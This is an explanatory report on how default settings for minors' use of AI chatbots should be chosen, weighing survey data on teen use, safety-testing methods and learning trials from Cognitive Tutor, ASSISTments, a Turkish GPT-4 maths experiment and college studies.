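# Learning gains, safety risks and the default settings of AI for minors

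## Default settings, age limits and the evidence needed to choose them

A default setting is one that applies unless someone changes it. An AI chatbot's defaults determine which topics it will discuss, whether it gives users finished homework, whether it plays a character, and whether anyone else learns what the user typed. Most AI chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Companies, schools and lawmakers must now decide which defaults apply to minors (people under 18).

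When a 14-year-old opens a chatbot at 10 pm, pastes in a maths worksheet and asks for the answers, the product first has to assign the user an age. It could use the birth date typed at sign-up, estimate an age from account activity, ask for proof, or treat everyone as an adult. It could then fill in the worksheet, give hints without the answers, give hints with a button that reveals the answers, or refuse because 10 pm falls inside an overnight block.

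Suppose the student finishes two problems, then types that they feel hopeless. The chatbot could keep talking like a sympathetic friend, give the number of a crisis line, or urge the student to wake a parent. The company could alert the parent, which is a good idea unless the parent is the reason the student feels hopeless. The software could also end the chat, but that would leave a 14-year-old alone at 10 pm. The company has to choose one of these responses as the default for every teenager who never opens the settings menu. If it sets no separate default for teenagers, they get the adult version.

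Four kinds of default cover most of the options:

- An open default gives the minor full adult access.
- A restricted default gives access with some features removed, such as romantic role-play or ready-made homework answers.
- A supervised default gives access with an adult in charge of the exchange, for example a tutor who approves each message before the student sees it. An email to a parent afterwards doesn't count, since no adult was in charge while the chat was going on.
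- A closed default gives no access.

One product can combine different defaults. It might be closed to children (under 13) and restricted for teenagers (13 to 17), or restricted for homework and closed for companionship. A minimum age is a closed default that ends when the user reaches that age.

Who can change the setting also matters. In OpenAI's teen mode, parents can schedule hours when new chats open in a tutoring mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) calls this feature "a default, not a lock" because a teenager can leave the tutoring mode by deleting a prefix.

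### Why defaults matter more than optional controls

People mostly leave settings alone. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes its writers' pooled analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, which found that people choose a preselected option about 27 percent more often on average. The effects varied widely, and *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that they ranged from −0.5 to 2, with an average of 0.68. It also notes that donation defaults did not increase donation at all in a separate 2018 policy study.

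Social media offers closer evidence because the users are minors. Instagram puts every teenager into a restricted Teen Account, and Meta, its owner, reports that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds have kept those restrictions. In October 2025 Meta added a content setting inspired by film ratings, also on by default, and *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (Meta, 2026) reports that 9 in 10 teenagers have kept it. By contrast, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had the optional parental supervision tool switched on by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report that Social Media Today quoted.

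The 97% figure overstates how strongly inertia keeps teenagers on the default settings, because a 14-year-old on Instagram can't loosen them without a parent's permission. It also excludes teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults.

Even fewer parents use optional tools elsewhere. In 2024 Discord told the US Senate that 15,000 parents had connected to 15,500 children's accounts, compared with roughly 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone. Snapchat reported 400,000 connected teenagers out of 60 million daily users under 18. Both rates are under 1%, as NBC News reported in *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. Discord's tool was less than a year old at the time, which explains a little of its low uptake.

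Parents report using parental controls more than the account counts from Discord and Snapchat suggest. In a study by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, and the polling firm Ipsos, 47% of parents said they made full use of the parental controls they had (Fortune, 2025). That study covered seven kinds of control, including web filters and spending limits, while Discord and Snapchat each counted connected accounts on a single product. The account counts are therefore the better guide to how many parents will use one new chatbot feature. If parents use chatbot controls as rarely, a protection that they have to find and switch on will reach very few minors.

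Litigation over social media has also led to proposed default limits for minors. Under a proposed settlement announced in August 2026, which still needed a court's approval, Meta would give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, plus overnight blocks. Parents would have to approve any change to either setting, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*.

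### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers the widest age range. It was published by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's technology and campaigns on it. In March 2026 the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 across the United States, reaching them through parents on its panel. Overall, 67% had used an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once. The share rose with age, from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. The figure for the youngest group raises doubts about how well age limits work, because ChatGPT, which respondents named far more often than any other AI as the one they use most, has a minimum age of 13.

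A larger share, 86%, had used AI of some kind, most commonly the AI summaries at the top of search results. People can use both those summaries and ChatGPT without an account, in which case an age setting attached to an account has no effect.

Among the respondents who used any AI, 89% had used it for fun and 85% for schoolwork, including 21% who used it for schoolwork every day. More than half (57%) had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems. The share discussing feelings or personal problems rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. But only 5% of the whole sample would take a personal problem to a chatbot first.

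*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for personal uses. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in autumn 2025. It found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, 54% had used them for schoolwork, and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Only 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's 37% is about a third when converted to a share of everyone surveyed, still far above 12%. But the questions differ, and Common Sense Media's wording, "discussing your feelings or personal problems", includes complaining about a friend, which a teenager may not think of as emotional support.

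The same researchers found that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and another 28% of parents weren't sure. Parents who don't know their teenager uses a chatbot won't adjust its settings.

The disagreement gets much worse with companionship. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user; Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is built for many tasks, but people can use it as a companion all the same. The most quoted statistic in this area comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which put the share of teenagers who had ever used one at 72%. Half a year later Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, asked about companionship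 in three countries and counted only frequent use. The surveys line up like this:

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever used an "AI companion", including ChatGPT or Claude used as one | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation; for emotional support or advice | 16%; 12% |
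| Bickham and colleagues, November–December 2025 | About 2,850 teenagers, 13–17, who had already used a chatbot | Often or almost always use chatbots to socialize for companionship | US 30%, Brazil 34%, France 13% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,032 US users of any AI, 9–17 | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% |

The 72% rests on a very broad definition of companions, quoted in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The questionnaire in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) told respondents to leave out homework helpers and assistants that just answer questions, but 13-year-olds may not have read that carefully. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*,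 that the number was high enough to make him wonder if some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. The sample also combined 719 interviews from a randomly recruited panel with 341 from a panel without random recruitment, according to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes*.

The 72% figure has still been quoted without its definition. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI use in children* (2026) told doctors that 72% of American adolescents use AI "for companionship". A more useful figure from the original survey is that about one in three teenagers had used an AI companion for social interaction or relationships. Setting the 72% aside, American estimates for some kind of personal use range from 12% of teenagers to somewhat over a third.

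### What each kind of evidence can establish

Surveys can't show whether a chatbot helps students learn. Common Sense Media found that 56% of young people who struggle to stay focused on assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other young people. So if AI users had lower grades, the software might have lowered them, or struggling students might be more likely to use it.

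A randomized trial avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign students, or whole classes, to use the software or carry on as usual. This makes the groups similar on average, even in things nobody measured, such as motivation. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the software caused the difference. The final test has to be unaided, meaning that students take it without AI, because a student with a chatbot open can score well without having learned anything.

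Researchers usually report learning gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose scores on a maths test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and an SD of 15. A tutor that adds 0.1 SD raises scores by 1.5 points. A student who would have scored 60, ahead of half of untutored students, now scores 61.5, ahead of about 54% of them. Researchers can use SDs to compare gains on tests with different scoring scales, but the same 1.5 points would be a larger fraction of an SD in a group whose scores are closer together.

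Trials have limits as evidence for choosing default settings. Most last weeks or months, and the company may have replaced the underlying model before the results are published. Researchers normally count every student they assigned to the software, including those who barely opened it. The results are therefore more useful to a school deciding whether to provide the software than to a parent who wants to know how nightly use would affect their child. Results from a classroom with a teacher present also may not apply to a child using the software alone at home at night.

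Researchers mostly cannot use trials to study severe harm, because no ethics board would let them assign teenagers to a chatbot to see whether it encourages self-harm. The evidence comes from other sources, each with its own weaknesses.

A case report is a detailed account of what happened to one person. It can show which messages a chatbot produced and in what order, and it can suggest how the harm came about, but it can't show how common such cases are or what would have happened without the chatbot. Case reports still influence policy quickly. Klein describes an assistant principal in Iowa who read a news story about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot and decided his district needed guidance on AI companions.

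In a lawsuit, a court can make a company hand over chat logs and internal emails that outside researchers would not otherwise see. But a complaint gives only one side's allegations, cases often settle before a court rules on what caused the harm, and the record covers only families who sue.

Surveys can measure how widespread an experience is if it's common enough to appear in a sample of about a thousand. Common Sense Media found that 17% of young chatbot users had seen a chatbot say or show something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. What they saw could range from a swear word to instructions for self-harm. The organisation also found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. It cautions that a single survey can't settle whether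 AI use leads to loneliness, loneliness leads to AI use, or something else drives both.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes testers who pose as teenagers, "from curious to vulnerable to provocative", and score a product's answers. They often repeat a prompt because the same chatbot can answer it differently each time. They rate each harm by its likelihood and its consequence. A negligible harm is never rated above "low" risk, however often it happens. A severe harm is rated at least "high" even when unlikely, and "unacceptable" once its likelihood rises to infrequent. The Institute doesn't average its scores into an overall rating, because good homework help could then offset a failure in a conversation about suicide.

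This is the most direct evidence about defaults, since the testers see what a teenager's account does. It doesn't measure how many teenagers send such messages or how many are harmed. Products also change during testing, and the Institute acknowledges that its before-and-after comparison of OpenAI's teen mode can't separate the effects of the new settings from those of any change to the underlying model.

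The evaluators have interests as well. Common Sense Media (2026), which runs the Institute, lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, and says the Institute keeps full editorial control. Common Sense Media also counts the users, rates the products and has backed legislation to ban companion chatbots for minors. Its data is still worth using, but these overlapping roles are a reason to seek data from other sources too. Companies that commission tests of their own products have the opposite interest. Meta, for example, hired the safety firm Alice to examine its teen settings and then announced the favourable results itself.

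Even with perfect studies of each kind, learning gains would be hard to weigh against severe harms. If a chatbot contributed to one serious injury a year for every 10,000 teenagers who use it, a year-long trial with 1,000 students using the chatbot would have about a 90% chance of recording no injuries. Across 10 million users, the same rate would mean 1,000 injuries a year. (The rate is invented; nobody knows the real one.) Counting cases in the news can overstate the harm, because once most teenagers use chatbots, many who reach a crisis will have been talking to one beforehand, whether or not it played any part.

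Learning gains and safety harms also have no common unit. A trial may show a small average gain across all students, while a severe harm falls on a few who may have gained nothing, and no statistical method can determine how many test points would make up for a death. Choosing a default is easier when the gain and the harm come from different features. For example, a company can switch off romantic role-play without making it harder for a 14-year-old to learn fractions. The choice is much harder when one feature produces both, as with a chatbot that will answer anything at 10 pm with no adult around.

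## Cognitive Tutor and other tutoring software before chatbots

Schools had tutoring software decades before chatbots. An intelligent tutoring system estimates what a student knows and gives prewritten hints on each step of a problem. The most widely used one, Cognitive Tutor, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its learning gains are a baseline that an AI tutor would have to beat.

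### How the software teaches algebra

*Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes an early version of Cognitive Tutor that ninth-graders used in three Pittsburgh high schools. In one problem, a rental company charges $585 for a truck plus 13 cents a mile, and the student has to work out how many miles $1,000 will cover. The student fills in a table, draws a graph and solves an equation on screen.

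The software contains a model of how students tackle such problems, written as if-then rules. Some rules produce correct steps, and others produce common mistakes, such as swapping the x and y coordinates. The software compares each student entry with what the rules produce. It flags a wrong entry immediately, usually without comment, but if the entry matches a known mistake, it displays a message explaining what went wrong.

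A stuck student can ask for a hint at any step. The default is a small hint, and the student has to keep asking to get more. In the truck problem, the first hint is that the cost depends on the distance and that the student already has the cost. The second gives the formula, 0.13 times the distance plus 585, and suggests rearranging it. Later hints give more detail about the equation.

The software also has to choose the next problem. For each skill, such as writing an equation with a negative slope, it keeps a probability that the student has mastered it. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out the standard way to update that probability, which needs four numbers:

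- Prior mastery (*p*) is the probability that the student already knows the skill.
- Slip (*s*) is the probability that a student who knows it gets the step wrong anyway.
- Guess (*g*) is the probability that a student who doesn't know it gets the step right.
- The learning rate (*t*) is the probability that a student who doesn't know it learns it from this attempt.

Suppose prior mastery is 0.40, slip 0.10, guess 0.20 and the learning rate 0.15, and the student answers correctly. Imagine 100 such students. Forty know the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. Sixty don't know it, but 12 of them guess right. Of the 48 correct answers, 36 come from students who know the skill, which is 75%. The general formula, with these numbers put in, is:

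*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*] = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The software then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill. It adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to about 0.79. A second correct answer would take it to 0.95. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.40 to about 0.22, even after the allowance for learning.

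The teaching guide *KT Learning Lab 1* says that only the first attempt at each item counts, and that a request for help usually counts as a wrong answer. A student who relies on hints therefore gets more practice at that skill, while one who relies on a chatbot for answers only finishes the worksheet sooner.

### The two-sigma claim

Much of the optimism about tutoring software goes back to a claim about human tutors. Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, reported that the average tutored student scored about 2 standard deviations (sigmas) above the average student in an ordinary class, which would put the tutored student ahead of 98% of the class. A tutor for every child costs too much, so Bloom challenged researchers to find cheaper teaching that worked as well. People have repeatedly claimed to have met this challenge, most recently Sal Khan, whose 2023 talk promoting the AI tutor Khanmigo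 was titled "The Two Sigma Solution".

Bloom's evidence came from the doctoral dissertations of Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned students in grades four, five and eight to an ordinary class, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", in which a whole class takes quizzes and each student then gets corrections and retests on what they missed. The experiments lasted 11 lessons over three weeks.

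Paul von Hippel reexamined both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* and found well-designed experiments with a real two-sigma gap. But the tutored students also got the quizzes, corrections and retests, and about an hour of extra instruction a week. Students who got mastery learning without a tutor already scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary class, leaving roughly 0.9 SD for the tutoring itself. The final test also covered only the three weeks' material, on topics that Anania and Burke had picked because the students didn't know them, and it's much easier to produce a big gain when everyone knows little of the material at the start.

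Von Hippel cites a 2020 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of 96 randomized studies of tutoring, none of which found a gain of two sigmas (2 SD). The average gain was 0.37 SD, which is still large by the standards of education research, where most programmes add 0.1 SD or less.

### How the software compares with human tutors

VanLehn (2012), in slides on a 2011 review, describes a common belief that tutoring works better the more often tutor and student interact. Answer-based software checks only the final answer. Step-based software, such as Cognitive Tutor, responds to each step of the working, and substep-based software also asks about the reasoning behind a step. A human tutor can interrupt at any moment, so according to this belief, human tutoring should be much more effective than the software.

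The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* summarizes a review which found that human tutoring raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations (SD), step-based software by 0.76 and answer-based software by 0.31. Human tutoring and step-based software came out nearly equal more because human tutors did worse than expected than because the software did especially well. People had expected about 2 SD from human tutors and about 1 SD from intelligent tutoring systems.

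Substep-based software had an effect of only 0.40 SD, which looks odd because it interacts with students more than step-based software does. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) offer a likely explanation in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Some studies compared students using substep-based tutors with students reading text taken from the tutor's own material, which is a tougher comparison than an ordinary class. When Kulik and Fletcher included only studies that used ordinary teaching as the comparison, the two types of software had almost equal effects.

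Their own meta-analysis covered 50 evaluations, with a median gain of 0.66 SD. That would move a middling student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. It's a misleading number for anyone choosing software for a school, though. More than half of the evaluations took place in colleges or other settings for adults, including US Navy training, and the average gain in elementary and high schools was 0.44 SD. The type of test made an even bigger difference:

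| Evidence | Gain on tests made for the study or course | Gain on standardized tests |
|---|---|---|
| Koedinger and colleagues, Pittsburgh | 0.7 and 1.2 SD | 0.3 and 0.3 SD |
| Kulik and Fletcher, all 50 evaluations | 0.73 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Kulik and Fletcher, Cognitive Tutor only | 0.76 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Human tutoring, 1982 meta-analysis cited by Education Next | 0.84 SD | 0.27 SD |

One defence of the larger numbers is that multiple-choice standardized tests don't measure what the software teaches. Cognitive Tutor trains students to turn a situation into a table, a graph and an equation, and a test without such tasks can't measure improvement in that skill. A less favourable explanation is that the comparison students never practised the kind of question used in the tests that produced the larger numbers.

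In Pittsburgh, students who used the software got 37% right on a test of translating between words, graphs and equations, against 15% in ordinary comparison classes. A small group from a selective academic track got only 12%, even though it had the best scores on the standardized algebra test. So the software classes had learned something that even strong students hadn't. But the test also measured who had taken the new course, so the gap is weak evidence of how much better the students had become at algebra in general.

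The Pittsburgh study wasn't randomized either. The 470 students in the software classes also got a new curriculum, and they spent only about 25 of their 180 class periods on the software. Koedinger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of the software and the curriculum. They found that earlier maths grades were slightly lower in the software classes, so a head start doesn't explain the gains.

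### The RAND trial: no gain, then a modest one

John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran a much stronger test. They matched similar schools, then randomly assigned them to use Cognitive Tutor Algebra I or keep their existing algebra course. The trial included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven American states, with about 25,500 students. Under the Cognitive Tutor program, students spent three days a week in classroom lessons and two on the software, and teachers got four days of training. The researchers measured results with a standardized algebra exam.

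In the first year the package made no significant difference. In the second year, with a new group, students in high schools using it scored about 0.2 SD higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Middle schools showed a similar gain in the second year, but it wasn't statistically significant.

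Even the high-school result is somewhat uncertain. A federal review of the trial, the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), gave the high-school experiment its top rating for design but listed neither year's difference as statistically significant.

Students used the software less in the second year than in the first. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, studied software logs from 18 of the high schools and found that the median student spent 33 hours on it in year one and 24 in year two. For comparison, two 45-minute sessions a week over a 36-week school year would come to 54 hours.

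By default, the software moved students to the next section once they mastered the current one or ran out of problems, but teachers could move a student at any time. In the Texas logs, the share of sections that ended with a teacher moving the student on rose from about 3% to 14%. Schools in several states also asked for topics in a different order.

Israni and colleagues estimate that overriding the default, by moving students on before they had mastered a section, probably lowered their scores, with big differences between classrooms. Teachers did this more in the second year, when the gains appeared, but a more plausible explanation for the gains is that teachers had learned to work with the software.

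A much smaller study of a geometry tutor, described by Kulik and Fletcher, supports the same conclusion. Students gained 0.96 SD with a teacher experienced in using such software, but those taught by two teachers new to it did 0.23 SD worse than students without the tutor. The new users treated the software as a replacement for teaching and marked papers while students worked. The experienced teacher walked round the room, helping students who were stuck and giving others harder questions. With only three teachers, the exact numbers are unreliable, but it seems plausible that what the teacher does during the session matters.

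### Homework software and the problem of getting students to use it

ASSISTments, a free online system, gives this kind of feedback on homework. Students get hints and learn at once whether an answer is right, and the teacher gets a report on what the class got wrong. In 2016 Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues published a randomized trial with 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 schools in Maine, where the state gave every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. Students in the ASSISTments schools scored about 0.18 SD higher on a standardized maths test at the end of the year. Their teachers chose the homework and saw the results, so the trial didn't test what happens when children use the software by themselves.

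The RAND and ASSISTments gains are both typical of maths practice software, which generally adds 0.05 to 0.20 SD in experiments, according to Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026). They put the average for human tutoring at about 0.3 SD. Software is cheaper, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year.

Those gains depend on students doing the work, and most don't when a school only gives them a login. Oreopoulos and Low note that the median American user of Khan Academy, a free site with lessons and exercises, practises for only a few hours a year. Companies' most impressive results often come from the small minority of students who use a product heavily, a pattern one researcher has called the "5 percent problem". Those students chose to practise a lot and might well have improved without the product.

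Oreopoulos and Low also report that gains are concentrated where schools set aside time for the software and teachers build it into their lessons. The school timetable is therefore the default that matters most for learning. If the school schedules two software sessions a week, every student gets some practice unless somebody cancels them, whereas with optional access each student has to choose to start. A school that buys the software without scheduling time for it shouldn't expect the gains found in the trials.

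Teachers can use tutoring software without letting it make every decision. In Pittsburgh, the software used mastery estimates to choose problems within a lesson, but all students moved to the next lesson after three or four class periods, whether or not they had mastered the current one. Teachers weren't sure how to run a class with students spread across different lessons, and the researchers still needed more data to refine their model of the skills.

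### What the software couldn't talk about

Cognitive Tutor drew every hint from a stock of messages about algebra. It could point out a wrong equation and display the next hint, but it couldn't discuss a student's explanation of why the equation seemed right. Some substep-based tutors held typed dialogues, but only about the topic of the lesson, such as physics or computer literacy.

This limited the teaching but removed most of the risks of open conversation. If a 14-year-old had typed "I feel hopeless" into the box for miles driven, the software would presumably have marked it as a wrong answer. It couldn't offer a crisis line, but it also couldn't encourage self-harm or play a romantic partner. Schools could give 12-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same hint settings without worrying about where the conversation might go.

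An LLM tutor can respond to a student's own explanation in ordinary language, which prewritten hints could not do. Unless its developer restricts the subject, it can respond just as readily to questions unrelated to algebra.

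## A Turkish school experiment with two versions of GPT-4

In autumn 2023, researchers added an LLM tutor to maths practice at a large high school in Turkey, then removed it before the exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* that students who had practised with an ordinary chat interface did worse on the exam than those who had used books and notes. Students who had used a second version, which gave hints instead of answers, did no better or worse than the group with books and notes.

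The three groups come close to a test of open, restricted and closed defaults for maths practice.

### How the lessons worked

Nearly 1,000 students took part, in about 50 classes across grades 9, 10 and 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths. The teacher began each session by reviewing a topic the class had already studied and solving examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems on their own, and finally sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem matched a practice problem that used the same idea. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

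The groups differed only in how they practiced. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to work with the textbook and their notes, without any device. The other classes got laptops with a chat window running on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Both versions of the chatbot came with the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. They differed in their system prompts, the hidden instructions that the model receives along with the student's messages.

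The researchers called the ordinary version GPT Base. Its prompt, which their 2024 preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* prints in full, told the model to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer got one.

GPT Tutor had a much longer prompt, written with the school's teachers. One problem asked for the line that passes through (−2, 3) and runs parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The prompt gave the solution step by step:

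- The original line has a slope of 2/3, and a parallel line has the same slope.
- The new line is therefore *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2).
- That simplifies to 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0.

It also listed likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2, with a suitable reply to each. The model had to ask for the student's working before it helped, start with as little information as possible and never give the full solution. It also had to ignore requests for role-play and refuse to discuss anything except the problem.

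The resulting guided tutor worked rather like Cognitive Tutor, but its hints were based on what the student had typed. A teacher and a staff member made sure nobody opened another website, but they didn't control the students' exchanges with GPT-4, so this wasn't a supervised default.

### Better practice, worse exams

The table gives the average for the classes without AI, and adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to that average:

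| Group | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

People usually quote these results as relative changes. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. But GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17%, which is about 5 marks out of 100, or roughly 0.2 SD. The loss is about as big as the gain that Cognitive Tutor produced in high schools in the second year of the RAND trial. But the two tests were very different. The Turkish exam came minutes after the practice and used problems that matched the practice ones, and effects measured on tests like that tend to be smaller on standardized exams.

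The 17% figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 3% to 30%. A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers registered before the trial, put the loss at about 11%. Including students who skipped the background survey gave an estimate of about 21%. All of these comparisons show a loss, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Classes that used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 marks lower on the exam than classes without AI, which is no clear difference. The margin of error allows for a gain of up to about 0.08 SD, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but not one as large as Cognitive Tutor or ASSISTments achieved. Students scored 65% in practice with GPT Tutor but 32% on similar problems a few minutes later, so very little of any benefit from the hints lasted until the exam.

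Students who used GPT Tutor did about 0.18 SD better than those who used GPT Base, so a school whose students would otherwise practise maths with ChatGPT open has good reason to want something like GPT Tutor. But classes with books and notes did just as well as those with GPT Tutor, even though the researchers bought 52 laptops and hired two IT specialists to run the sessions. A school that can get students to practise with a textbook therefore has no reason, based on these results, to switch.

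### The evidence that students copied

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores by teaching students incorrect maths. Bastani and colleagues checked this by asking it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time. In 42% of its replies the method was wrong, and in 8% only the arithmetic was wrong.

Those wrong methods lowered scores on the practice problems. But the researchers found no sign that students did especially badly on the matching exam problems, as they should have if they had picked up the methods.

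GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. A student following the working would be much more likely to notice that 7 × 8 had become 54 than to notice a flaw in an unfamiliar method. The similar effect suggests that many students copied the answer without reading how GPT Base had reached it. The researchers concluded that students were using the chatbot as a "crutch", which let them finish the practice problems without thinking them through.

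The chat logs fit that explanation. In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to GPT Base just repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, requests for the answer had risen to 36%. Students with GPT Tutor started similarly, with 31% repeating the question. By the fourth session, though, their most common opening message was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help working out the problem (22%). They also spent 13% more time with the chatbot than students with GPT Base.

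The logs don't record what students did on paper before typing, so some of those who asked for the answer may have been checking their own. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them. A third version that had the correct solutions and gave them on request would have shown which difference mattered more.

Students misjudged how the AI had affected them. After each exam, they rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base rated neither lower than the classes without AI did. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than the classes without AI, but they hadn't. They were also willing to give up 3.7 more minutes of exam time than those classes in exchange for a chatbot's help.

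This is a serious problem for any protection that a student has to switch on. OpenAI's Study Mode, for instance, offers guided help to students who choose it, but a 15-year-old who doesn't know that copying has hurt their learning has little reason to do so. The GPT Tutor students couldn't switch to ordinary ChatGPT when they got tired of hints, so the trial is evidence about a guided default that students can't turn off.

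### College students who gained from AI

Trials with adults have produced better results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. They chose about half the students at random, allowed them to use AI and gave them an ordinary ChatGPT account, already logged in. About 70% of that group used it.

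All the students then took a short test without AI. Those who had been free to use AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 SD). A week later, all the students took an unannounced test, also without AI, and the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). The later result is statistically weaker, since a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time even if AI made no difference.

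The immediate gain has a different weakness, which is that students in the AI group were more likely to cheat on the first test by looking things up. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody admitted to cheating on the later test, and the proctors saw none.

A research assistant then read the chat logs to see what students had used ChatGPT for. Contractor and Reyes distinguish "augmentation", in which the chatbot explains ideas or comments on the student's own writing, from "automation", in which it does the work. The 46 students who used it only for augmentation were 0.34 SD ahead of the group without AI on the first test and 0.24 SD ahead a week later. The students who used it only for automation handed in essays 1.5 SD better than those of the group without AI. When they wrote by themselves a week later, they had lost this advantage entirely, and their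 test scores had dropped slightly below those of the group without AI.

There were only seven of those students. They also chose how to use ChatGPT themselves, so they may have cared less about the topic from the start. When an AI model sorted the same conversations, it put 18 students in the automation group. The pattern matches the Turkish one but would be very weak evidence on its own.

The best-known positive result comes from Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested a custom-built AI tutor with students in a physics course for life-science majors. Each student learned some material from the tutor, alone at home, and some in an "active learning" class, where students work through problems together with an instructor. They learned more from the tutor in less time. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to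 physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the study included 194 students, who learned about twice as much from the tutor.

An active-learning class is a tough comparison, which makes the result more impressive. But the researchers had built the course's content and teaching methods into the tutor, so it was more like GPT Tutor than ChatGPT. The trial doesn't show how the same students would have done at home with a general-purpose chatbot. It also measured learning immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered by the end of the course.

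### Why the results might differ

Age is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but nobody has run the same trial on both age groups, so its effect is unknown. The Turkish students were in grades 9 to 11, while those at Middlebury were 20 on average. Both American colleges are also highly selective. Adults may be better at judging when a chatbot is helping them. The Middlebury students allowed to use AI guessed that it had added 3.0 points to their later test score, close to the actual 3.9, whereas the Turkish students misjudged its effect. Being an adult isn't enough protection, though, because the students who had ChatGPT write their essays were adults too.

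The tasks were also very different. In maths practice, working out the answer is the exercise, and a student who gets the answer from a chatbot has skipped it. Someone who asks ChatGPT how CRISPR finds the right piece of DNA still has to read the explanation, and the test afterwards covers facts of that kind. The American students were also learning something new, and those at Middlebury got only 30% of the multiple-choice questions right before they began. The Turkish students were practising topics their teachers had already taught them twice, which left a tutor less to add. I expect a 14-year-old's homework to include both kinds of task, often on the same evening.

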